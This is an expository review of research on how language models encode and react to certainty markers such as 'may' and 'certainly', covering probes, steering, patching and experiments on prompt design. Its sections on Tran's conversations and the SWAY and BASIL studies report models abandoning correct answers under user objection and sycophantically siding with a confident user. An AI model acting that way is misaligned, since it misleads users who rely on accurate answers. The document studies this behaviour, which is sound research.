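# Probing language models for epistemic uncertainty and its effect on their reasoning

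## The question and the tools it needs

Language models process a lot of text whose writers were unsure of what they wrote. A doctor might write "the ECG is consistent with infarction" or "the ECG may be consistent with infarction". Both sentences link the same recording of the heart's electrical activity to a heart attack, but the second expresses less certainty. Words and phrases that indicate how certain a writer is, such as "may", "I think" and "certainly", are *epistemic markers*. They include *hedges*, which lower the stated certainty, and *strengtheners*, which raise it. Two prompts that differ only in the marker form a *minimal pair*. Researchers use these pairs to test whether a model represents the difference internally, whether they can read out that representation reliably, and whether it affects the reasoning that follows.

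"Uncertainty" can mean three things in this example. The first is the doctor's uncertainty, which the word "may" expresses in the prompt regardless of what the model computes. The second is the model's *internal uncertainty*. After the sentence, the model may put nearly all its probability on a heart attack or spread it over several diagnoses, and the numbers it computes along the way may reflect that spread. The third is *stated confidence*, the confidence the answer expresses in words ("almost certainly a heart attack") or as a figure ("80%").

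Suppose the model gives infarction a probability of 0.9 after either sentence, but writes "possibly an infarction" after the hedged one. The marker has then changed the model's stated confidence but not its internal uncertainty. Or the probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after the hedged sentence while the answer reads "this is an infarction" both times. A researcher who measured only the wording of the answers would miss this second effect.

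In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) measure stated confidence by interrupting a model once it has reached an answer and adding the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They use the probabilities of the ten digits to calculate an average score, which they treat as a rough outward sign of an underlying state. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) further divide internal uncertainty into uncertainty that shows in the output probabilities and uncertainty that the model could put into words. Both studies are mainly about the model's own uncertainty rather than the wording of the prompt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) examines models that are told to hedge their answers precisely. A word like "may"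 counts as stated confidence when it appears in such an answer, but not when it appears in the prompt, where it expresses someone else's doubt.

Statisticians also distinguish uncertainty by its source. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information reduces it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin toss, where no extra context or training data will improve on a forecast of 50% heads. The doctor's "may" is epistemic because the patient either has or has not had a heart attack, and a blood test would help settle which.

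It is less clear which kind of uncertainty the model has. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) counts ambiguous input as aleatoric and notes that the two kinds are hard to separate fully. If the hedge makes the model spread its probability more widely, the model may know too little cardiology, or the sentence may leave the diagnosis open for any reader. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a much larger model as a proxy for the truth. Where a small model is unsure of the next token and the large one is not, the small model probably lacks knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the small models' internal states predicted where the larger model would be more confident. This result also concerns the model's own uncertainty.

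### Inside the model

A model splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which refines them, and the model uses the result to compute a probability for every token that could come next (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024).

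The refining works by addition. Each token has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. With h(l, t) for the vector at layer l and token t,

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t).

Here a is the output of the layer's attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of its multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the stream as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. An *activation* is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, such as h(l, t).

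*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention gives a token information only from itself and the tokens before it. In the minimal pair, the activations at "ECG" are therefore identical in both runs. They first differ at "is" and "may". They also differ at "infarction" because attention has carried information forward from the marker, and perhaps also because "may be" moves the word one position later. A researcher has to choose which layer and token to examine, and that choice can determine what there is to find.

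### Reading an activation and changing it

Much of this work rests on a simplifying assumption, that a property such as certainty corresponds to a *direction* in the space of activations, so that moving along it means more or less of the property. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and no universal law. An activation with two numbers, instead of the usual hundreds or thousands, is enough to show what researchers do with it. Take the ECG sentence and another about an X-ray and pneumonia, and suppose that a model computes these activations for the last token at some layer:

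| Sentence | "is consistent with" | "may be consistent with" |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, infarction | (2, 1) | (2, 4) |
| X-ray, pneumonia | (4, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Average | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |

A *linear probe* estimates the probability that a sentence contains a hedge as

p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

The product w·h multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, b is a constant, and the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with 0 going to 0.5. Training means choosing w and b so that p fits labelled examples. Here w = (0, 2) and b = −5 fit well. Both plain sentences give 2×1 − 5 = −3 and a p of 0.05, and both hedged ones give 2×4 − 5 = 3 and a p of 0.95. The first number, in which the two classes overlap, has a weight of 0 and so doesn't affect p.

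*Difference in means* needs no training. It subtracts the plain average from the hedged one, which gives the direction (4, 4) − (3, 1) = (1, 3). The first number is 1 rather than 0 only because of the X-ray sentence. If that sentence's effect is an accident, more examples should average it out. Cheng and colleagues used 100 activations from each side to find a direction that separates high from low stated confidence.

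*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding (1, 3) once to the plain ECG activation turns (2, 1) into (3, 4), which the probe scores at 0.95; adding half of it gives (2.5, 2.5) and a score of exactly 0.5. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. Here, (2, 4) from the hedged twin replaces (2, 1). The remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher checks whether the model now answers the plain sentence as it would have answered the hedged one. Steering can create a vector that neither sentence produces, such as (3, 4), whereas a patched vector always comes from a real sentence but also carries over any other differences between the two runs.

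Researchers often grade a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for hedging gives two hedged sentences scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two plain ones 0.7 and 0.2. The hedged sentence scores higher in three of the four hedged-plain pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gave every hedged sentence 0.51 and every plain one 0.50 would reach 100%, although its scores would be useless as probabilities.

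Reasoning models work through a problem in writing, called the *reasoning trace*, before they give a final answer. Within the trace, Cheng and colleagues mark *answer proposals*, sentences that reach an answer at which the model could stop. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts as a proposal, but the bare guess "Maybe the answer is X" does not. *Backtracking*, a return to check or revise earlier work, often follows a proposal. In the three open models they studied, 84–89% of traces contained a single distinct answer, yet the models proposed it five to nine times on average. A hedge in the prompt could thus add several rounds of checking without changing the final answer, so the final answer alone is a coarse measure of the hedge's effect.

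### Three questions in order

Three questions need separate answers, because a yes to one does not answer the next. The first is whether the marker is encoded in the activations, the second is whether a researcher can read the encoding reliably, and the third is whether it changes the reasoning that comes later.

The two runs are certain to differ somewhat, because different tokens produce different vectors; replacing "ECG" with "tracing" would also produce a difference. The difference counts as an encoding of certainty only if it recurs across sentences and wordings. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) gives an example involving wording in the prompt. Its prompts weigh two weekdays against each other, in steps from "Certainly X, not Y" to "Perhaps X, perhaps Y", and their last-token activations lay along lines associated with the weekdays. The same arrangement appeared when frequency words, odds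 or percentages replaced the certainty words, so the effect of one particular word can hardly explain it.

A probe can still succeed for the wrong reason. In the ECG pair, the hedged version contains the word "may" and is one word longer, so a probe trained on many such pairs could reach an AUROC of 100% by detecting either difference. A probe that detects the word "may" would wrongly label "visitors may stay until eight" as hedged, although "may" gives permission there, and would miss the hedge in "the ECG is perhaps consistent with infarction".

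Even if the readout survives such checks, the model may not use what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The probe might then detect the hedge without error while the model gives infarction a probability of 0.9 after both sentences and recommends the same treatment. A changed answer would not prove that the model uses the doctor's certainty either. If "may be" often comes before lists of alternatives in the training text, the model might name more diagnoses after it through that association alone, without using any representation of the doctor's certainty. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

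### From behaviour to a full programme

In 2023, researchers studied these questions only through models' behaviour. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, put 50 markers into trivia questions and recorded how accuracy changed. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, later examined the activations of three small models. The contrast between "is consistent with" and "may be consistent with" comes from their abstract.

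*Controllable Epistemic Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Srivarshinee S, 2026), a three-page proposal, then brought the whole programme together. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published it in March 2026, in the Undergraduate Consortium of its annual conference. It proposes varying words such as "might", "could" and "probably" in otherwise fixed inputs and comparing what the model writes. Probing would then locate the layers and components that represent the difference, patching would trace how it passes through the network, and steering would test whether changing the activations changes the model's response to it.

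If that succeeds, users could adjust a model's "epistemic sensitivity" much as they adjust temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The proposal also includes a benchmark in several languages, including medical and legal tasks, that would label each input with a level of sensitivity and measure how well the outputs match it. Srivarshinee S expects the work to take six to eight months for one language and one model.

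The proposal reports no results. Its one illustration shows responses to two medical prompts, one with "should" and the other with "could". Swapping these words can change what a doctor ought to do as well as how sure the writer is. The proposal also describes Zhou and colleagues as having studied markers in model outputs, but they put the markers into prompts, so there was already behavioural evidence on the effect the proposal sets out to explain. The adjustable setting needs a yes to all three questions and a standard for how much a "may" ought to change an answer. The proposal refers only to predefined levels of sensitivity, without explaining how to set them.

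## Writing prompts that differ only in certainty and measuring the answers

The prompts need to differ only in certainty. The "should" and "could" in the 2026 proposal differ in other ways too. The experimenter then has to show that the answers change with the certainty. If they don't, a probe may still find the marker in the activations, but there is no change in behaviour to explain with patching or steering.

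### Hedges, strengtheners and words that can be either

Zhou and colleagues used categories from linguistics to sort the markers in their 2023 experiment. Hedges include *plausibility shields*, such as "I think" and "maybe", which lower the speaker's commitment to a claim, and *approximators*, such as "about" and "kind of", which make the claim itself less precise. The researchers left out approximators because trivia questions have discrete answers, so "about Paris" would make no sense as the capital of France.

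Strengtheners also come in two kinds. *Boosters* such as "undoubtedly" and "I'm certain" express certainty. *Factive verbs* such as "know" and "realize" presuppose that what follows is true, even when they are negated. "He doesn't realize that the shop is closed" still implies that the shop is closed, but "he isn't certain that the shop is closed" doesn't.

*Evidentials* name the source of information, and they can raise or lower certainty. Zhou and colleagues counted "Wikipedia confirms it's" as a strengthener and "rumor says it's" as a hedge. They also counted "Wikipedia says it's" as a hedge, although many readers would take it as support. An average over hedges depends on decisions like this one, so it is worth recomputing it without the disputed markers.

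"Must" and "should" cause a different problem because they can also express duty. "The patient must be diabetic" draws a conclusion about the patient, but "the patient must be fasting" is probably an instruction. Zhou and colleagues coded "it must be" as a factive strengthener and "it should be" as a hedge. The factive label is debatable, since "it must be raining" usually signals that the speaker is inferring it. After "What is the capital of France?", only the reading about certainty makes sense, but in medical and legal prompts both readings can. A past form often removes the ambiguity, as in "the patient must have had a heart attack", which can hardly be an order. Adverbs such as "possibly" and "certainly" avoid the problem.

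People also disagree about how much certainty a word expresses. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the linguistic research, reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common. They also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it describes deafness than when it describes insomnia, even if both are equally prevalent. Speakers also hedge out of politeness, especially towards a boss or a teacher. A model therefore has no single correct probability to assign to "possible". Researchers can still expect the words to fall in order, with "possibly" below "certainly", as long as they keep the event the same and use several wordings for each level of certainty.

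A statement with no certainty marker can read as nearly certain, rather than as a midpoint between certain and uncertain. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capitals and had them choose between relying on the answer and looking it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after a strengthener, and about as often after a plain opening such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A study that compares only hedged and plain prompts may therefore cover most of the range of certainty for people, but researchers would need to measure whether it does for a model.

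### What else changes with the marker

With adverbs, the two sentences in the ECG pair can have the same number of words and the marker in the same place, as in "is possibly consistent with" and "is certainly consistent with". Their token counts can still differ because one adverb may be split into two pieces, so the researcher has to run both sentences through the model's own tokenizer. The plain version needs a filler word that doesn't express certainty or doubt, as in "is here consistent with", to keep later words in the same positions.

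The position of a marker also affects the answers. In a side experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty worked examples that taught it to attach a marker to its own answers. Accuracy was 63% when the marker came before the answer ("I think it's Paris") and 80% when it came after ("Paris. I think"). The model produced these markers itself, so the experiment concerned stated confidence, but prompts that compare "possibly" with "certainly" should likewise keep both words in the same position.

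Rare phrases can also hurt a model's answers simply because it has seldom met them. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*,

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the phrase's tokens).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones. "I'm certain it's" and "evidently it's" may have very different perplexities. Using several markers at each level of certainty, with perplexities that overlap between levels, prevents the effect of rare wording from being mistaken for the effect of expressed uncertainty.

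In multiple-choice prompts, the order of the options can also affect the answer. If infarction is always option A and the model leans towards A, a marker that makes the model rely less on the sentence will look like a marker that favours infarction. Running every prompt in both orders exposes this. The instructions around the question matter as well. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge everyday moral conflicts from Reddit. When they varied only the task format, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, two structured formats led to the same verdict in just 67.6% of cases. Any comparison between markers therefore has to keep the format fixed, and repeating it in a second format shows whether the result depends on the first.

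The effect of a certainty marker is hardest to separate from the effect of the answer it accompanies. If a prompt includes "I'm certain it's Sydney" and the model replies "Sydney", the stated certainty may have influenced the reply, or the model may have repeated the only city in the prompt.

### Nine prompts for one question

Crossing the stance with the stated answer separates the two. Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and add one sentence to it:

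| Stance | No answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | I possibly know this. | It's possibly Canberra. | It's possibly Sydney. |
| Neutral | I know this. | It's Canberra. | It's Sydney. |
| Certain | I certainly know this. | It's certainly Canberra. | It's certainly Sydney. |

The top and bottom cells of a column have the same length and the same answer, so comparing them isolates the effect of the marker. The neutral row is one word shorter and would need a filler word to match. Comparing "It's Canberra" with "It's Sydney" isolates the effect of the answer.

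Suppose that a researcher does this for many questions and finds these accuracies:

| Stance | No answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 70% | 88% | 50% |
| Neutral | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Certain | 71% | 91% | 30% |

Changing "possibly" to "certainly" raises accuracy by 1 point when the prompt states no answer and by 3 points when it states a right one, but lowers it by 20 points when it states a wrong one. The opposite effects for right and wrong answers mean that the model gives a stated answer more weight when the speaker is certain of it. The difference between these effects, 3 − (−20) = 23 points, measures how much more. If "certainly" merely disturbed the model, accuracy would have fallen in all three columns.

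With the same figures, the apparent effect of certainty can reverse if hedged and certain prompts state wrong answers at different rates. If three quarters of the hedged prompts state a wrong answer, their accuracy is 0.25 × 88 + 0.75 × 50 = 59.5%. If only a quarter of the certain prompts do, their accuracy is 0.75 × 91 + 0.25 × 30 = 75.75%, so certainty appears to help by about 16 points. With equal shares of right and wrong answers, accuracy averages 69% for the hedged prompts and 60.5% for the certain ones, so certainty hurts by 8.5 points. Natural text is likely to have this imbalance because people tend to hedge when they are more likely to be wrong, and a researcher who collects hedged and unhedged sentences from the web will reproduce it.

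### How large a change counts

A marker can change many answers without changing average accuracy, for example by turning 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Counting the changes in each direction, question by question, reveals the effect.

Some of those answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of their 2,939 unaltered dilemmas three times and found that verdicts varied between runs in 4–13% of cases, depending on the model. Editing irrelevant details changed 7.5% of verdicts, mostly within that noise, while retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%, well above it. So if 8% of answers change when a hedge is added, the hedge may have had no effect. Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs nearly identical, but a trivial edit can still change a close decision. It is therefore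 better to compare the hedge with a control edit of the same size, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", than with repeated runs.

The scoring also needs checking. Programs often count a reply as correct if it contains the right name, so they give credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the answer is Hopper. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives this example and reports that a closer reading of Mistral-7B's answers cut the number of corrected errors on one question set from 49 to 39. Markers make this scoring error more likely, because a model that doubts the user's suggestion may well mention it before rejecting it.

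### The 2023 experiment

Zhou and colleagues filled only the first of the three columns, because their prompts never stated an answer. They had GPT-3 continue prompts of the form "What is the capital of France? I think it's". The marker was part of the prompt but also opened the model's own reply, so the model had to complete an unsure speaker's sentence. The experiment therefore tests how a model continues after a marker, and gives little evidence about how it weighs another person's doubt.

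The researchers wrote 50 templates: 31 hedges, 18 strengtheners and a bare "It's". They took 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the quiz show Jeopardy, and added 53 about capitals, a set they called CountryQA. Every answer was a single common word, so that they could read off its probability. They let the model write ten tokens and counted the reply as correct if the answer appeared among them.

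GPT-3 answered more accurately after hedges than after strengtheners, averaging 47% and 40% across the four question sets. The researchers had thought it likely that the models would either ignore the markers or do better after a confident opening, because they would be imitating a confident speaker. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Some templates differed much more. On the capitals questions, accuracy was 14% with "We realize it's" and 100% with many other templates.

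Factive verbs account for much of the gap. The researchers coded 11 of the 18 strengtheners as factive, and factive templates consistently lowered accuracy. Evidentials raised it in three of the four sets. Of the nine marked templates that did best on TriviaQA, seven mention a source such as Wikipedia, "the internet" or a textbook, and two of those seven are strengtheners. The kind of marker may therefore have mattered as much as the certainty. On Jeopardy, some strengtheners were among the best templates. "It must be" did better than any other marked template, and "With 100% confidence it's" and "Undoubtedly it's" were also in the top ten. Asking the question with no added words scored higher than all of them, at 45% compared with 39% for "It must be".

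The researchers then repeated the test on five other models. The order of hedges and strengtheners held in all but the smallest, which got under 10% right either way, though the gap was not significant in the next smallest:

| Model | Hedges | Boosters and other strengtheners | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 7.9% | 9.1% | −1.2 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 27.2% | 25.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 33.3% | 31.3% | 2.0 |
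| GPT-3 Davinci | 46.8% | 39.2% | 7.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 64.2% | 58.9% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 79.3% | 2.9 |

The gap was largest in Davinci, the main GPT-3 model, and had shrunk by more than half in GPT-4.

Percentages gave a finer scale. With phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's", accuracy usually peaked between 70% and 90% and dropped at 100%. In 21 of 28 comparisons, the model assigned the right answer a lower probability at "100%" than at "90%". The stated percentage was a poor guide to accuracy. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 answered 57% of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

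### Why certainty might have hurt

Templates might differ in accuracy because some phrases are rarer than others. Zhou and colleagues compared each template's perplexity with its accuracy on TriviaQA and found a correlation of −0.03, which is practically none. This rules out rarity as a general explanation across the 50 templates, though it could still explain the difference between a particular pair of phrases.

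Next they looked at GPT-3's internal uncertainty. Among the questions it got right, the right answer had slightly less probability after hedges than after strengtheners in three of the four sets (53% against 55% on TriviaQA, for example), so hedges did not appear to make the model more confident in the right answer. However, hedged prompts led to more correct answers, so their average probably includes harder questions, which alone could lower it. The spread of probability over the words other than the top candidate is more direct evidence, and it was more even after hedges in all four sets. This is a small link between uncertainty expressed in the prompt and uncertainty in the model.

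Their preferred explanation was the training text. They counted markers in text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which is part of the Pile, a large public training set. Strengtheners appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 times in answers, while hedges appeared 222 times in questions and 436 times in answers. For example, people asking for help write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while those answering write "I think this should work". A model that has learned this pattern might associate hedges with good answers.

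The counts for single phrases weaken the argument about strengtheners. "I know" makes up 245 of the 280 strengtheners in questions and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without it, strengtheners are equally common in both, at about 34 and 35 per million words, and "it must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. The argument about hedges holds up better, because even without "I think", the most frequent hedge, they are about twice as common in answers. The training text could therefore explain why hedges help, but it does little to explain why "I'm certain it's" hurts. Percentages have a separate explanation, since in a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 22 expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

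The researchers' side experiment with fifty worked examples went against their main finding. Openings that expressed certainty gave 67% and uncertain ones 59%. Whether hedges or strengtheners gave the higher percentage therefore depended on how the researchers set up the task, even within one model.

### Separating the stance from the stated answer

Tran filled in the other two columns, with conversations. A model answers a trivia question, and the user replies. The reply contains a speech act (asking again, agreeing or objecting) and may also contain an answer, right or wrong. Everything up to the reply is identical. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 119 of 200 first answers were right and 81 were wrong:

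| The user's reply | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Objects, gives no answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Stating the right answer corrected 57 errors, and stating it with an objection corrected 65. An objection alone corrected 12. Tran concludes that almost all of the effect comes from the answer in the message and almost none from the stance. In every full-size combination of model and question set that Tran kept, the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

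The evidence is strong for corrections but weaker than the conclusion suggests for right answers, because an objection that contained no answer overturned 71 right answers, nearly as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did. Tran interprets this as instability without a direction. That may be so, but a stance that overturns 60% of a model's right answers has a large effect on its behaviour.

Objecting is also different from being certain, and only a few of Tran's prompts vary the certainty itself. "I think it's", followed by the right answer, corrected 29.5% of errors, while everyday phrasings that named the right answer averaged 27.5%. In a later test on the 81 errors that had survived one more request for an answer, a hedged right answer corrected 79% and a plain one 78%, so the hedge made no visible difference. In both cases, though, the stated answer was right, and the model may have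 recognised it at once. In the invented example above, the marker had most of its effect on wrong answers, which these figures don't cover.

Tran also measured the model's confidence in four ways, and the measures did not change together. When the user objected and gave the right answer, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5%, but Qwen's stated confidence fell by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability of the words in its answer rose by 0.09, while the probability it assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true hardly changed on average.

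The fourth measure was a linear probe. Tran averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of each first answer, trained the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, and applied the same frozen probe before and after the user's reply. The probe's score rose by 0.64 when an answer became right after a correction. But it also rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that the model kept when the user asked again, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. On this model, the score followed the answer the model was holding on to rather than the truth. After the user had argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for correctness on held-out questions dropped from 85% to 65%.

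This result about internal uncertainty is narrow. When the probe scored the questions it had trained on, the rise on persistent errors appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set. On new questions, it held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models. Tran's two original hypotheses about the probe and stated confidence also did not meet the standards Tran had set in advance, so most of the findings are exploratory. They still raise a practical concern for marker experiments, because a probe that measures correctness well in one kind of prompt may measure something else after the user has spoken.

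### Degrees of certainty, and who expresses them

Bhalla and Gligorić vary the degree of certainty directly in *SWAY* (2026), a study of *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to side with the user. They added a sentence such as "Maybe it's A", "It's probably A" or "It's certainly A" to questions with two possible answers, and paired each with its opposite ("Maybe it's not A"). Their score compares how often the model chooses A after the two versions:

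S = log₁₀ [(P(A after a push towards A) + τ) / (P(A after a push away from A) + τ)].

The constant τ, one in a million, prevents division by zero. A model that chooses A in 80% of cases after the first prompt and 40% after the second has a score S of log₁₀ 2, or 0.3. A model that chooses A equally often after both scores 0. Because the stated answer and its negation appear at every level of certainty, a change in S from "maybe" to "certainly" is due to the certainty marker. The measure also works for questions with no correct answer, like those in the three question sets used: moral conflicts from Reddit, comparisons of two long answers, and debate questions.

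Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, S generally rose with certainty. When the prompts were plain statements, Mistral's score on the moral conflicts rose from 0.54 with "maybe" to 0.68 with "probably" and 0.70 at the highest certainty, so the factor between the two pushes grew from about 3.5 to 5. The grammar of the sentence mattered at least as much. When Llama 4 Scout compared long answers, its score stayed near zero if the user asked a question ("Isn't it certainly A?"), but rose with certainty from 0.28 to 1.83 if the user used the imperative.

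Not all of that last jump can be attributed to the certainty marker, because the low-certainty imperative, "Consider that maybe it's A, will you?", also ends with a tag that the high-certainty one, "Consider that it's certainly A", lacks. The plain statements are closer to minimal pairs. Very high scores also need careful interpretation, because the constant τ caps them at about 6. Mistral scored 5.97 in one condition, and a different τ would have changed that score substantially.

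There were exceptions to the rule. For statements ending in "isn't it?", Llama's score fell from 0.21 to 0.10 as certainty rose. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved against the user when the user was certain, averaging −0.35. So a strengthener can push one model towards the stated view and another away from it.

Prompts that differ in certainty can also differ in who holds the view, as "I'm certain" and "Dr Lee thinks" do. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests the same belief with different speakers. Models estimated the probability of an outcome with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person's belief, and with the same belief in the user's own voice. The tasks were forecasts of how conversations would end and judgments of what is moral or culturally acceptable. The paper measures the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a move from 50% to about 63%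 counts as 0.55.

Llama 3.2 3B shifted by 0.55 in total between prompts with no opinion and prompts with the user's belief, but a third person's belief shifted it slightly the other way, by −0.08. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.40 in total, and 0.32 of that appeared with a third person's belief alone. Llama responded to the belief being the user's, while GPT-4o mini responded mostly to the opinion itself, whoever held it. Researchers who gave hedges to the third person and strengtheners to the user would have mistaken the effect of whose belief it was for an effect of certainty.

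Atwell and colleagues point out that an opinion can be evidence, so it is rational for a model to move somewhat towards it. They asked the models to give their probabilities in words, so the results concern stated confidence. The opinion could have changed what the models reported without changing their underlying confidence.

A small check in the same study comes close to a marker experiment. Llama 3.2 3B moved by 0.48 in total when "thinks" replaced "believes", and by 1.11 when "is pretty sure" did. These shifts are in log-odds, so the first would take a model from 50% to 62% and the second from 50% to 75%. The stronger wording added more when the user held the view (0.63) than when a third person did (0.36). The check covers only one small model and one pair of phrases, which also differ in length.

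### Whether the 2023 result survives

Models still respond to markers of certainty, and the later experiments show this with better controls than the 2023 templates had. Their results neither confirm nor refute the ranking of hedges above strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues found that ranking with prompts that stated no answer, whereas Tran, Bhalla and Gligorić, and Atwell and colleagues all put an answer or an opinion into the prompt. The gap had shrunk to three points in GPT-4, which got about 80% of the questions right, so repeating the experiment with stronger models would require harder questions for a gap to show.

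*SWAY* found that, in most cases, certainty makes a model more likely to follow the user. If so, when the prompt states an answer, certainty should raise accuracy if the user is right and lower it if the user is wrong. Tran's results seem to conflict with this, since hedged right answers worked as well as plain ones. One possible explanation is that a model can recognise the right answer to a trivia question but depends more on the user when asked whether video games make children smarter. Giving the model hedged and certain wrong answers to the same trivia questions would test this.

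It is also unclear how far these results apply to models that reason before they answer. Bhalla and Gligorić allowed a single token in their main test, and Tran asked for short answers. When Bhalla and Gligorić made the models work through five steps, one of which was to consider the opposite suggestion, most scores on the debate questions fell close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 at the highest level of certainty. This suggests that reasoning can remove much of a marker's effect. But Bhalla and Gligorić told the models to set the user's view aside as part of these steps, and a reasoning model may not do that without the instruction.

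Accuracy on trivia is a crude measure of how uncertainty affects reasoning, because there is no rule for how much a "maybe" should change a model's answer when it is asked to name a capital. For some sentences, logic provides a rule. From "the key may be in the drawer" and "if the key is in the drawer, Ann will find it", it follows that Ann may find the key, but not that she will. A model that concludes "Ann will find it" has dropped the hedge, and a researcher can mark the answer wrong without deciding what probability "may" stands for. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested language models on inferences with "might" and "must" in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Even the best models made basic mistakes, though they made fewer when prompted to reason step by step.

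## Reading a marker from the activations

If a marker changes the answers, the model must process the two prompts differently, but the answers don't show where or how. To find out, a researcher records the activations for both prompts and compares them. A model with 16 layers computes 640 activations for a prompt of 40 tokens, so the researcher has to choose a token, a layer and a way to measure the difference. A poor choice can give a clear result that has little to do with certainty.

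### Which token

Activations differ between any two words, so a probe trained on activations at the marker itself can distinguish "possibly" from "certainly" even if the model does nothing further with the marker.

Reading the activations at the marker is also too early, because the words that settle its meaning can come later. "The patient may eat after the scan" gives permission, and "the patient may have pneumonia" expresses doubt. The two sentences are identical up to and including "may", so their activations at that word are identical too, and no probe can distinguish the hedge from the permission there.

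It is better to test a later token that both prompts share, such as "infarction" or the full stop after it in the ECG pair. The full stop starts from the same vector in both prompts, so if the prompts are equally long, any difference there must have come from the marker through attention. The model has also processed the whole clause by that point. The difference may still reflect only which word was used, so the researcher needs several markers for each level of certainty and some sentences in which "may" isn't a hedge.

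The model computes the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt, such as the colon in "Diagnosis:". A difference in activations there is closer to the model's behaviour but harder to interpret. If the model is about to name a heart attack after the plain sentence and suggest a blood test after the hedged one, the activations will differ because the answers do. A probe could then separate the prompts without finding any representation of the doctor's doubt.

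In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested how much the choice of token matters. Their texts described beakers of coloured liquid, then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. They used linear probes to predict each beaker's final contents from a single token in the opening description. The probes did best on tokens that described the beaker in question, especially the word for its colour. On tokens about other beakers, they did little better than always guessing the most frequent outcome. In texts from a written adventure game, however, probes that used the mention of a different object did only one to three points worse. So failing to find a marker at one token doesn't show that the information is missing elsewhere.

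BART and T5, the two models in that study, read their input in both directions, so the activations for the opening description could contain information from later instructions. Most marker studies use models in which information about a marker can appear only at the marker and after it.

### Which layer

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, examined activations for behaviours such as refusing a request. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the activations for examples of refusing and complying overlapped at layer 9 and separated at layer 10. Across the behaviours they studied, the separation appeared about a third of the way through the model.

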